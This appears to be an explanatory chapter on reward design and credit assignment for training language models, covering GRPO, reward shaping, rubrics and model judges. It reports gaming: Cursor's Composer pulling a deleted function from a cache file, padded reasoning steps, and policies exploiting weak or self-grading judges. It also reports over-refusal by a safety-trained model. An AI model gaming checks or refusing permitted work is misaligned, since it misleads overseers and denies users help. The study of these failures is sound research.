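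PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. For each token it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

The value model learns from the same end-of-answer scores, so its early predictions are poor. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that researchers still debate how good they become. The value model is also another large model to train and keep in memory.

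Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, does without a value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer i is its score compared with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

GRPO compares only whole answers and makes no estimates at points within them. Every token in an answer therefore gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the paragraph on the break clause or states the wrong deposit.

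### Eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one task and one of them passes the tests. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful program has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the eight long answers.

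If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 0.99⁸, or about 92%, chance of containing no success. Developers have several ways to deal with this.

Training can start with easier tasks. At a 10% success rate, only 43% of groups contain no success, and the policy may then improve enough to attempt the harder tasks. The tasks have to get harder as the policy improves, though, because at a 99% success rate 92% of groups contain no failure. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's account of how it trained its 2026 coding agent, reports that the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. For some of them, an agent deleted a feature from a working codebase and Composer had to rebuild it, with the existing tests as the reward. Composer sometimes found shortcuts, such as recovering a deleted function's signature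 from a leftover cache file.

Sampling more answers to each prompt also helps, but it can take many. With a 1% success rate, 53% of groups of 64 answers still contain no success. Reducing that to 5% takes 299 answers per prompt.

Developers can also drop groups in which every reward is the same. This keeps them from diluting the update, but the compute used to write their answers is still wasted. At a 1% success rate, the policy would have to write about 1,300 groups to fill a batch with 100 useful ones. Dropping groups also means the policy doesn't train on the hardest tasks, where it most needs to improve.

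Partial credit gives failed answers different scores. If one failed program passes three of ten tests and the others pass none, that program has a positive advantage. Jin and colleagues' reward for web applications gave partial credit, and a rubric can do the same for prose. The partial score has to track real progress, or the policy will learn to get only the easy points.

A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so all-failure groups are mainly a problem with pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO has a different weakness with reward models, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small differences up to about the same size as large ones. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 give advantages of about +1.6, 0, −0.4 and −1.2, while rewards of 0.53, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 give +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. If the small differences are noise, GRPO trains on them as strongly as on real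 differences in quality.

### How much information a score carries

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scores at the end of long tasks contain very little to learn from, in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). When a model learns to predict text, every token is a lesson. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and Ord estimates that a model still gains about 3 bits per token for most of this training, because by then it can guess much of the text. A pass-or-fail reward contains at most

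$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per episode, where p is the success rate. This is 1 bit at a 50% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%, since a failure that everyone expected is hardly news.

An episode of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a model writes a million tokens for a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half, which gives a millionth of a bit per token. The lawyer's score for the lease answer gives more information per token because it has more possible values and the answer is short. A mark from 1 to 10 contains at most 3.3 bits, or about 0.004 bits per token for an answer of some 800 tokens.

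Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may use much less of the information in ordinary text. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to learn whether a task succeeded but not to learn the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Finer scores raise the limit, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

He guesses that the shortage shows up as a lack of breadth, so that reinforcement learning makes models very good at what they practise but improves other skills less than pre-training did. His only evidence is game-playing programs and the general pattern of recent progress. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reports that, on benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, a 10,000-fold increase in computing for reinforcement learning typically produced the same gain as a 100-fold increase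 in computing when answering. That fits the argument, but it doesn't establish that sparse information is the cause.

### Why it works anyway

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics with rewards computed only from finished answers, so a model can make progress even when each reward carries little information. This is partly because averaging over many answers does some credit assignment by itself.

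Suppose a lease answer earns a point for the right deposit and another for spotting the break clause, and the policy gets each right half the time. Four typical answers look like this:

| Deposit | Break clause | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | spotted | 2 | +1 |
| right | missed | 1 | 0 |
| wrong | spotted | 1 | 0 |
| wrong | missed | 0 | −1 |

Every token in an answer gets the same credit, but over the four answers the right deposit gets a total of +1 and the wrong one −1. The update therefore moves the policy towards the right deposit, even though none of the scores was for the deposit alone. Learning the effect of each part gets harder as answers get longer. If the score depends equally on 50 independent parts, each accounts for 2% of the variation, and detecting the effect of one part takes roughly 25 times as many answers as it would with two parts.

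RLHF also benefits from starting with a model that already writes reasonable answers, so training mostly has to choose among things the policy already does. The KL penalty makes it hard to reach an answer that the starting model would almost never write. The reward model gives graded scores, so even two mediocre answers can be compared. RLHF answers are also short, typically about 500 tokens according to Zhang, compared with 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and a single wrong command on the third turn would have lowered the probability of dozens of correct actions after it.

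So the reply to Ord is strongest for ordinary chat and weakest for long agent tasks, where the starting model often fails and a single score, which may be just pass or fail, covers hundreds of decisions.

### Which extra rewards are safe

An obvious remedy is to add rewards along the way, but the policy may learn to collect them without completing the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

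They proved which extra rewards avoid this. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state, which for a language model is the text so far. An extra reward of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Here γ is the discount on later rewards, usually 1 for text. With γ at 1, the extra rewards over a whole answer cancel except for Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The start is the same for every answer to a prompt. If Φ is 0 for every finished answer, all answers receive the same total bonus and their ranking stays as it was. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any extra reward that lacks this form, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy the best one.

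A developer might set Φ to 0.1 for each different clause that the lease answer has covered so far. Covering three clauses adds 0.3 to the reward along the way, and the last token subtracts the same 0.3. The useful tokens get a bonus early, but the answer's total reward doesn't change. If the developer instead adds 0.1 for every mention of a clause and never subtracts it, ten needless mentions add a full point, which could outweigh the lawyer's judgment of the advice.

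Rewards for reasoning steps encourage the same kind of padding. If every correct step earns 0.9, a two-step proof earns 1.8, while the same proof written in ten trivial steps earns 9. Averaging the step scores doesn't prevent padding. A proof with one sound step (1.0) and one doubtful step (0.3) averages 0.65, and adding eight obvious steps that each score 1.0 raises the average to 0.93, even though the doubtful step hasn't changed.

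The theorem covers only the best policy. Training may stop long before it finds that policy, and extra rewards can make the policy it ends with better or worse.

### Dividing up the reward model's score

Some researchers have tried to get more detail out of an existing reward model. Chan and colleagues' method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), uses the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, which determine how much each token contributes to calculating the score. Each token receives the final score multiplied by its share of the attention.

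Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, have the reward model score the answer after every token. A token's reward is the change in the score:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

If a question asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, most of the credit for a correct reply can go to the opening "Yes".

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits an answer's score among its words, phrases or sentences using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The method adds these pieces to a blank answer in every possible order, records how much each one changes the score when added, and averages the changes for each piece.

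For example, an answer about a lease might open with the wrong deposit and then give good advice on the break clause. The reward model scores a blank answer at 0, the deposit sentence alone at −0.1, the break-clause advice alone at 0.6 and the whole answer at 0.4. The deposit sentence makes up a quarter of the text and receives 30% of the attention.

| Method | Wrong deposit | Break-clause advice | Total |
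|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score on the last token | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Equal share for every token | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| ABC | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| RED | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| SCAR | −0.15 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

ABC rewards the wrong deposit because attention weights are never negative, a limitation Chan and colleagues acknowledge. RED's scores depend on the order of the text, so the deposit would have received −0.2 if it had come second. SCAR averages over both orders.

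All three papers justify their methods with the shaping theorem. Strictly, though, the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the text so far, and ABC and SCAR use the finished answer. A simpler argument works when these methods replace the final score completely. Their rewards add up to that score, or in RED's case to the score minus a constant for the prompt, so the best policy is the same.

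Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. With ABC, it matched ordinary RLHF's best average reward in fewer than half the steps. For a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the average reward during training was 6.55 with ABC and 5.78 with the whole score at the end. Splitting the score equally among all tokens achieved 6.44, or 86% of the improvement, without any information about which tokens mattered. Ordinary RLHF became unstable when the researchers required longer film reviews, and splitting the score equally was enough to prevent this.

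Li and colleagues found something similar when they added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Training still worked better than when the whole score came at the end. In both experiments, much of the benefit seems to come from receiving reward earlier, which makes the value model's task easier, and less from crediting the right words.

The methods rank differently from paper to paper. Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on a set of general questions and measured an average reward of 1.46 with ordinary PPO, −0.43 with ABC and 3.48 with RED. GPT-4 judged the RED-trained model's answers better than the starting model's 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for ordinary PPO. With LLaMA3, RED raised the reward from 3.97 to 5.63, but the gap between wins and losses in GPT-4's judgments barely changed, as the win rate rose from 38.0% to 44.5%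 and the loss rate from 25.5% to 31.5%. When LLaMA3 summarized Reddit posts, RED raised the reward slightly and the win rate fell from 79.0% to 78.5%.

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, SCAR had the highest reward on all three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge, preferred SCAR's summaries to those of ordinary RLHF 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred its chat answers 56.3% of the time. Equal shares scored lower than ordinary RLHF on chat, at 6.17 against 6.93. Cao and colleagues report scores after training, while Chan and colleagues report averages during training, so equal shares may speed up the early stages without improving the final model.

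Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of possible combinations doubles with every added unit. Cao and colleagues limited the computation by grouping words into phrases or sentences and using an approximation. On summaries, with one run of each method, dividing the score among single tokens produced less reward per hour of computing than ABC, while dividing it among phrases produced more than either ABC or ordinary RLHF.

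RED and SCAR both rely on scores from reward models, which learn from finished answers. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis proposal by one of SCAR's developers, objects that these models score partial answers inaccurately and presents SCAR as the solution. But SCAR also has the reward model score incomplete text, with blanks where the missing phrases were, which is probably even less like the model's training data than half an answer.

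Dividing the score among parts of the answer doesn't correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, these methods may just teach the language model confident wording faster.

### Scoring reasoning steps

A developer can instead collect new judgments about the parts of an answer. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did this for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labelers marked about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers used those labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step. For each of 500 competition problems, they used this model to choose the best of 1,860 solutions. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. They used the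 step scores only to select solutions, not to train the policy.

DeepSeek tried scoring individual reasoning steps while developing R1 but gave this up, and reported three problems. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, a policy trained against a model that scores steps ends up exploiting that model, which then has to be retrained repeatedly. DeepSeek still thought such models were useful for ranking finished answers.

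A later approach estimates the value of each point in a solution without step labels. The policy finishes the solution several times from that point, and the share of correct endings is the point's value. If eight of ten continuations from just before a step are correct, but only two of ten from just after it, the step has an advantage of −0.6. These changes in value have the form that the shaping theorem requires, so with accurate estimates a policy can't gain reward by padding its answer. But the method needs a checkable final answer and many extra samples.

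It is also harder to apply to agents. Zhang shows that replaying an action gives an unbiased estimate of its effect only if the replay restores everything that could influence the result, which for an agent includes its files, its tools and the web pages it was using. Logs alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its runs and every run succeeds. The logs would look the same whether the agent restarted the server only when a crash would otherwise have made the run fail, or the restarts were unnecessary and would have ruined the other runs. Of 42 papers that Zhang examined in detail, 32 proposed methods for coping with the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps.

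A lawyer could mark each paragraph of the lease answer separately, to distinguish the good advice on the break clause from the mistake about the deposit. But marking each answer would cost several times as much, and two lawyers could disagree about every paragraph.

### Written feedback in place of a number

A reviewer who gives an answer 7 out of 10 usually has reasons for the score. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of that reasoning they keep, from the full critique to a single number.

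Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, kept the whole comment. They collected answers with written feedback on each, and trained the model to produce the answer when given the prompt and the feedback. After this training, a developer who wants a good answer puts praise in front of the prompt. In the ideal case, the model's new probabilities are

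$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

where c is the feedback and p(c | x, y) the chance that answer y would receive it. Suppose the starting model writes answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and a reviewer would call A "correct and clear" 10% of the time and B 80%. The products are 0.08 and 0.16, so a model asked for an answer that is "correct and clear" writes B two-thirds of the time.

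In a second stage, the model was repeatedly prompted for answers that would earn praise, and it trained on the feedback those answers actually received. A 7-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same reviewer, reached 38.4%. The model had clearly learned what the comments meant, since its accuracy on one benchmark was 68.5% when the prompt asked for praise and 17.1% when it asked for a damning review.

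A difference of 0.3 points is a tie, and the comments should have had a larger advantage if turning a comment into a number throws away most of its value. Mathematics may be a poor test of this, because correctness matters there more than anything else a reviewer could mention. The reviewer was a language model, GPT-5-nano, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with comments from people. When GPT-5-nano imitated the vaguer comments of ordinary users, accuracy was 2.5 points lower. The first stage also relied on knowing the right answers, because Luo and colleagues discarded prompts on which all eight attempts were correct or all eight were wrong.

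Comments can cause their own problems. Luo and colleagues asked their model for answers that would earn praise, including praise for being concise. The answers got shorter, received more praise for concision and got shorter again, until the team removed comments about length. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained to act on criticism may also act on mistaken criticism.

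Two papers use a language model as a coach, which gives lessons instead of a score. In *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), the coach compares an answer with a rubric and extracts lessons that guide the policy's training. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) also trains the coach, rewarding it when its lessons lead to a correct second attempt. Coaches trained only on mathematics also gave better lessons for text games and for following instructions. The paper describes this as carrying over beyond verifiable tasks, but all of its tests were scored automatically, so whether such a coach could improve advice on a lease is an open question.

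Cursor uses comments for credit assignment. An agent's run may contain hundreds of tool calls, and one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. To correct such a mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the faulty turn. The hint makes the model less likely to call the wrong tool and more likely to call a valid one. For that turn only, Cursor then trains the model to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to those with it. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole run.

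In the lease answer, the hint could go just before the wrong deposit and give the correct one, one month's rent. The correction would then not affect the paragraph on the break clause. Someone still has to find the mistake and write a correct hint. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as for faulty tool calls, but introduced it together with harder tasks and more training, and did not publish a measurement of the hints' effect.

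## Scoring answers with rules, rubrics and model judges

A reward model learns what lawyers value in an answer about a lease from thousands of choices. A developer can instead ask a lawyer to write down what makes a good answer, then have a program or a language model check every answer against that text. The checks are heuristics, simple rules or cues that stand in for a full judgment of quality. Fixed rules cover things a program can count, such as words. Rubrics contain weighted criteria, which usually require a language model to check. A model judge can also compare two whole answers or apply a broad written principle to them.

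### Fixed rules

For the lease, a program could deduct points from any answer that runs over 700 words, cites no clause number or contains a stock phrase such as "it is important to note". These rules take almost no compute and always give the same result, but unlike an exact check on the rent, they don't measure anything the tenant wants. The length limit is a proxy for whether the tenant will read to the end. The policy can meet that limit by cutting the advice on repairs, and can avoid the banned phrase by using a different cliché.

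Such rules work better as limits on some other score. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses checks on format and length this way. A failed check can block or reduce the reward, while a model judge assesses everything a program can't.

### The rubric formula

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays consistently. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that give one overall mark, rubrics that mark several qualities separately, and rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria. With yes-or-no criteria, the usual reward is

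$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where s_i is 1 if criterion i is true of the answer and 0 otherwise, and w_i is its weight, which is negative for a fault. The bottom line adds up only the positive weights, so a faultless answer that meets every criterion scores 1. Developers usually raise negative totals to 0.

Here is a rubric for the lease, with two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
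|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the break clause favours the landlord | 5 | yes | yes |
| States that leaving early costs €2,400 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Asks how long the tenant means to stay | 2 | no | yes |
| Makes a claim that the lease doesn't support | −4 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

A scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8 and B scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.6. If the penalty were 1 instead of 4, B would score 0.9 and come first. The two answers tie when the penalty is 2. If GRPO trained on just these two, any penalty above 2 would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, so the policy would learn to imitate A. Any penalty below 2 would swap the signs, and the policy would learn to imitate B. The designer has to set the penalty by deciding how much harm an unsupported claim does compared with the good of a useful question, because the lease doesn't determine it.

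Smaller choices in the scoring formula also matter. An answer that gets only the €2,400 right and makes an unsupported claim totals −0.1, which becomes 0, the same score as a blank page. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives credit for avoiding each fault and divides by the sum of all the weights, here 14. A then scores 0.86, B 0.71 and a blank page 0.29. A and B keep their order because this version only shifts and rescales the totals.

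### From broad principles to specific rules

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, used a language model instead of human raters to judge harmfulness. The model read two answers and a written principle, then picked the answer that fitted the principle better. A reward model learned from those choices.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" lets the judge decide what counts as harmful. Their employer, OpenAI, wanted to control details such as whether a refusal should include an apology. Human raters didn't reliably give it that control either. Some had preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

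Their alternative broke the policy into short statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user". A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer, and training used

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and φ_i is the probability for statement i. The team didn't set the weights by hand. For a request that the model should refuse, they generated one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better answer in each pair outscored the worse by at least 1. With only about 20 weights for each type of response, this took minutes on a laptop. People labeled just 518 answers, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions.

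Researchers who knew the policy well then assessed answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The gain over helpfulness data alone looks small here but was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where 96.0% of answers were safe with the rules and 69.3% without them, according to automatic grading. With human labels, 99.8% of answers to those prompts were safe, so the weakness of human labels was over-refusal. In a first attempt, the model trained on human labels had refused every harmless test request because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The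 rules depended on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 43.8% correctly.

### A rubric for every question

Refusals follow much the same rules whatever the request, but good medical advice depends on the question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each of about 40,000 medical and science questions its own rubric. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and each rubric has 7.5 criteria on average. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the rubric awards 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and 4 for explaining why a full correction would be risky.

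A rubric criterion should have a negative weight only if meeting it makes an answer worse. One of their sample science rubrics gives −1 to "must not incorrectly assume" something, which taken literally penalizes every answer that avoids the mistake. In training, they phrased such criteria as things to get right and gave them a positive weight of 0.9.

GPT-4o-mini scored a 7-billion-parameter model's answers during training. In one version, it checked each criterion separately and a program added up the weights of those the answer met. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, which generally worked better. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained on these whole-rubric marks scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on marks given without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice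 science test, the gain was 7%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from the model adapting to its judge. This is much less of a concern for the multiple-choice result.

A smaller experiment trained on some of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
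| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Leaving out the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional made little difference (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). A weight can still reverse a single ranking, as in the lease example, but only when each answer is better on a different criterion. Across thousands of rubrics these reversals may largely cancel out, though not if a developer uses the same badly chosen penalty in every rubric.

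### Checklists and weak judges

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues at Cohere tested rubrics on instructions with several parts, such as a request for two mystery novels in a numbered list, with authors, reasons and a set closing phrase. DeepSeek-R1 turned each of about 56,000 instructions into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that a judge marked as met. The final score came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, so a model couldn't raise it just by satisfying the judge.

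Their model started at 73.9%. Training with exact checks as the reward brought it to 88.9%, and training with model judges gave:

| Reward | 20-billion-parameter judge | 120-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| One judgment of the whole answer | 80.8% | 85.6% |

The checklist helped the weaker judge but made no clear difference to the stronger one. Averaging several verdicts cancels some of a judge's independent mistakes, and a stronger judge makes fewer of them. The drawback is that an answer that omits the authors still earns 0.8, even if the user needed them.

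The source of the checklist affected scores more than the size of the judge did. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, the model scored 75.1% when trained with its own checklists, 82.4% with checklists by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the dataset's true list of requirements.

### Comparing answers instead of marking them

Like a human rater, a model judge may find it easier to compare two answers than to mark each one. In Jia and colleagues' system, the judge first lists the main differences between two answers and then writes weighted criteria for that pair, guided by a general document on how to write rubrics. It scores each criterion from −2 (first answer much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program computes

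$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where v_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight. If one lease answer is much better on the break clause (weight 5), slightly worse on costs (weight 3) and equal on tone (weight 2), it wins by (10 − 3 + 0)/10, or 0.7. Comparing all pairs among eight answers would take 28 comparisons, so the system picks one answer at random and compares the other seven with it. Jia and colleagues report that this judge outperformed trained reward models on four benchmarks, and that using it in place of a reward model improved the trained policies.

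Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured how much it helps to have the judge compare answers instead of marking each one separately. They used a fixed rubric to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. The trained model beat the original in 57.5% of test comparisons when the judge had marked each story during training, and in 69.6% when the judge had compared stories. In a related experiment on health questions, comparing answers raised the gain only from 13.4% to 14.6%. They suggest comparison helped less there because health criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects, are easy enough to mark directly.

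### Qualities that nobody listed

What a rubric leaves out matters more as a policy follows the rubric more closely. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a strong judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with those of the untrained model. These three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not.

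On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics may have encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to correctness or things it should avoid. Facts that belong in an answer are easy to list, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. The researchers didn't train on rubrics with a different balance, so they showed only a correlation between the weights and the decline.

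*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar decline to the use of a weighted sum, in which several easy points can make up for missing the one decision that matters. Given the message "My baby has a fever", a model trained this way wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text. Before any training, the researchers had edited answers to see how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9.

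They then kept the criteria fixed and changed how the reward combined them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the results on the full checklists and on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed were the most important:

| Reward | Physicians' key criteria | Full checklists |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
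| Points only for complete groups of criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

A developer could group the first two criteria for the lease, so that the 8 points depend on both the warning and the €2,400. An answer with the warning and the question but no figure would then score 0.2 instead of 0.7. But grouping recovered only about a third of the loss in the medical experiment, and no rubric method matched the untrained model's 54.1. A model trained only to imitate example answers from the same dataset reached 66.3, with about the same checklist score as the best rubric method, but its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. With the weighted sum, the key score fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in creative writing, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

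### Judges with tastes and blind spots

A model judge may favour whichever answer it reads first. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models compare 596 pairs of film scripts in both orders, and more than 80% of the preferences stayed the same. The rest changed either because of the order or because the models judged differently on a second reading. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant bias towards one position, but requires twice as many comparisons.

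A judge's bias toward longer answers is hard to isolate, because a longer answer can meet more criteria and so score higher even with an unbiased judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum of criterion scores made medical answers four times as long, but shortening them barely helped, so length alone wasn't the problem.

Judges from different companies can also disagree sharply, which a developer who uses only one judge won't see. When the same researchers showed two judges pairs of science answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer in 90.3% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 1.2%.

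Dash and colleagues had a model grade its own answers during training. It approved more and more of them while its IFEval score fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. The model may have favoured its own style, but training also changed how it judged, so it may just have learned to approve any answer. With labeled examples and a penalty for generous grading, the best run reached 77.0%, slightly above its starting score.

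Even a judge with no particular preferences makes mistakes, and a model learns to exploit them during training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two training judges with their panel of three stronger models. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A developer can make that less likely by splitting "warns about the break clause and states its cost" into two criteria, though this also makes it easier for an answer to earn points for meeting only one of them.

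Other researchers have built tools to catch this early. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants a known bias in a judge to observe when a policy starts to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge from another model family to grade the policy every 20 steps, and tracks the gap between the two judges' scores.

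Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers y with the rubric C in its prompt, then calculated

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

per token. The gap is normally negative and moves towards 0 as the policy learns to do unprompted what it would do with the rubric in view. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's own scores were still rising.

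### Rubrics that change during training

Rubrics can also stop being useful because the policy has learned to meet their criteria. If all eight answers in a group warn about the break clause, the 5 points for the warning don't raise any answer's score relative to the others. The criterion still guards against forgetting, since an answer that dropped the warning would lose points, but the policy learns nothing new from it. The policy also learns nothing from a criterion that no answer meets.

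Tian and colleagues' method, RARE, replaces criteria that every answer in a group fully meets. In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the elements the user requested. GPT-5.4 compared the scripts and wrote a new criterion about whether the ending explained the earlier clues, which it did in only some of them. A second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, then rescored the scripts. For the lease, RARE might replace a criterion about mentioning the break clause with one about leaving the tenant unsure what the clause would cost.

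On a 100-point test of script quality, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.7 before training, 72.0 with fixed rubrics and 75.8 with RARE. Replacement criteria that described flaws worked better than those that described virtues, which gave 74.0. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the test, so the scores may be biased towards its own standards for a good script. Human judges also preferred RARE, but the evidence is limited. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority favoured RARE in 38 and fixed rubrics in 13.

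Motwani and colleagues instead introduced criteria one at a time. When they trained a story-writing model on a single criterion, overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, so they added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest got half the weight and the earlier ones shared the rest, so three criteria had weights of ¼, ¼ and ½. A frozen copy of the original model compared the stories, and each story's reward was its weighted share of wins.

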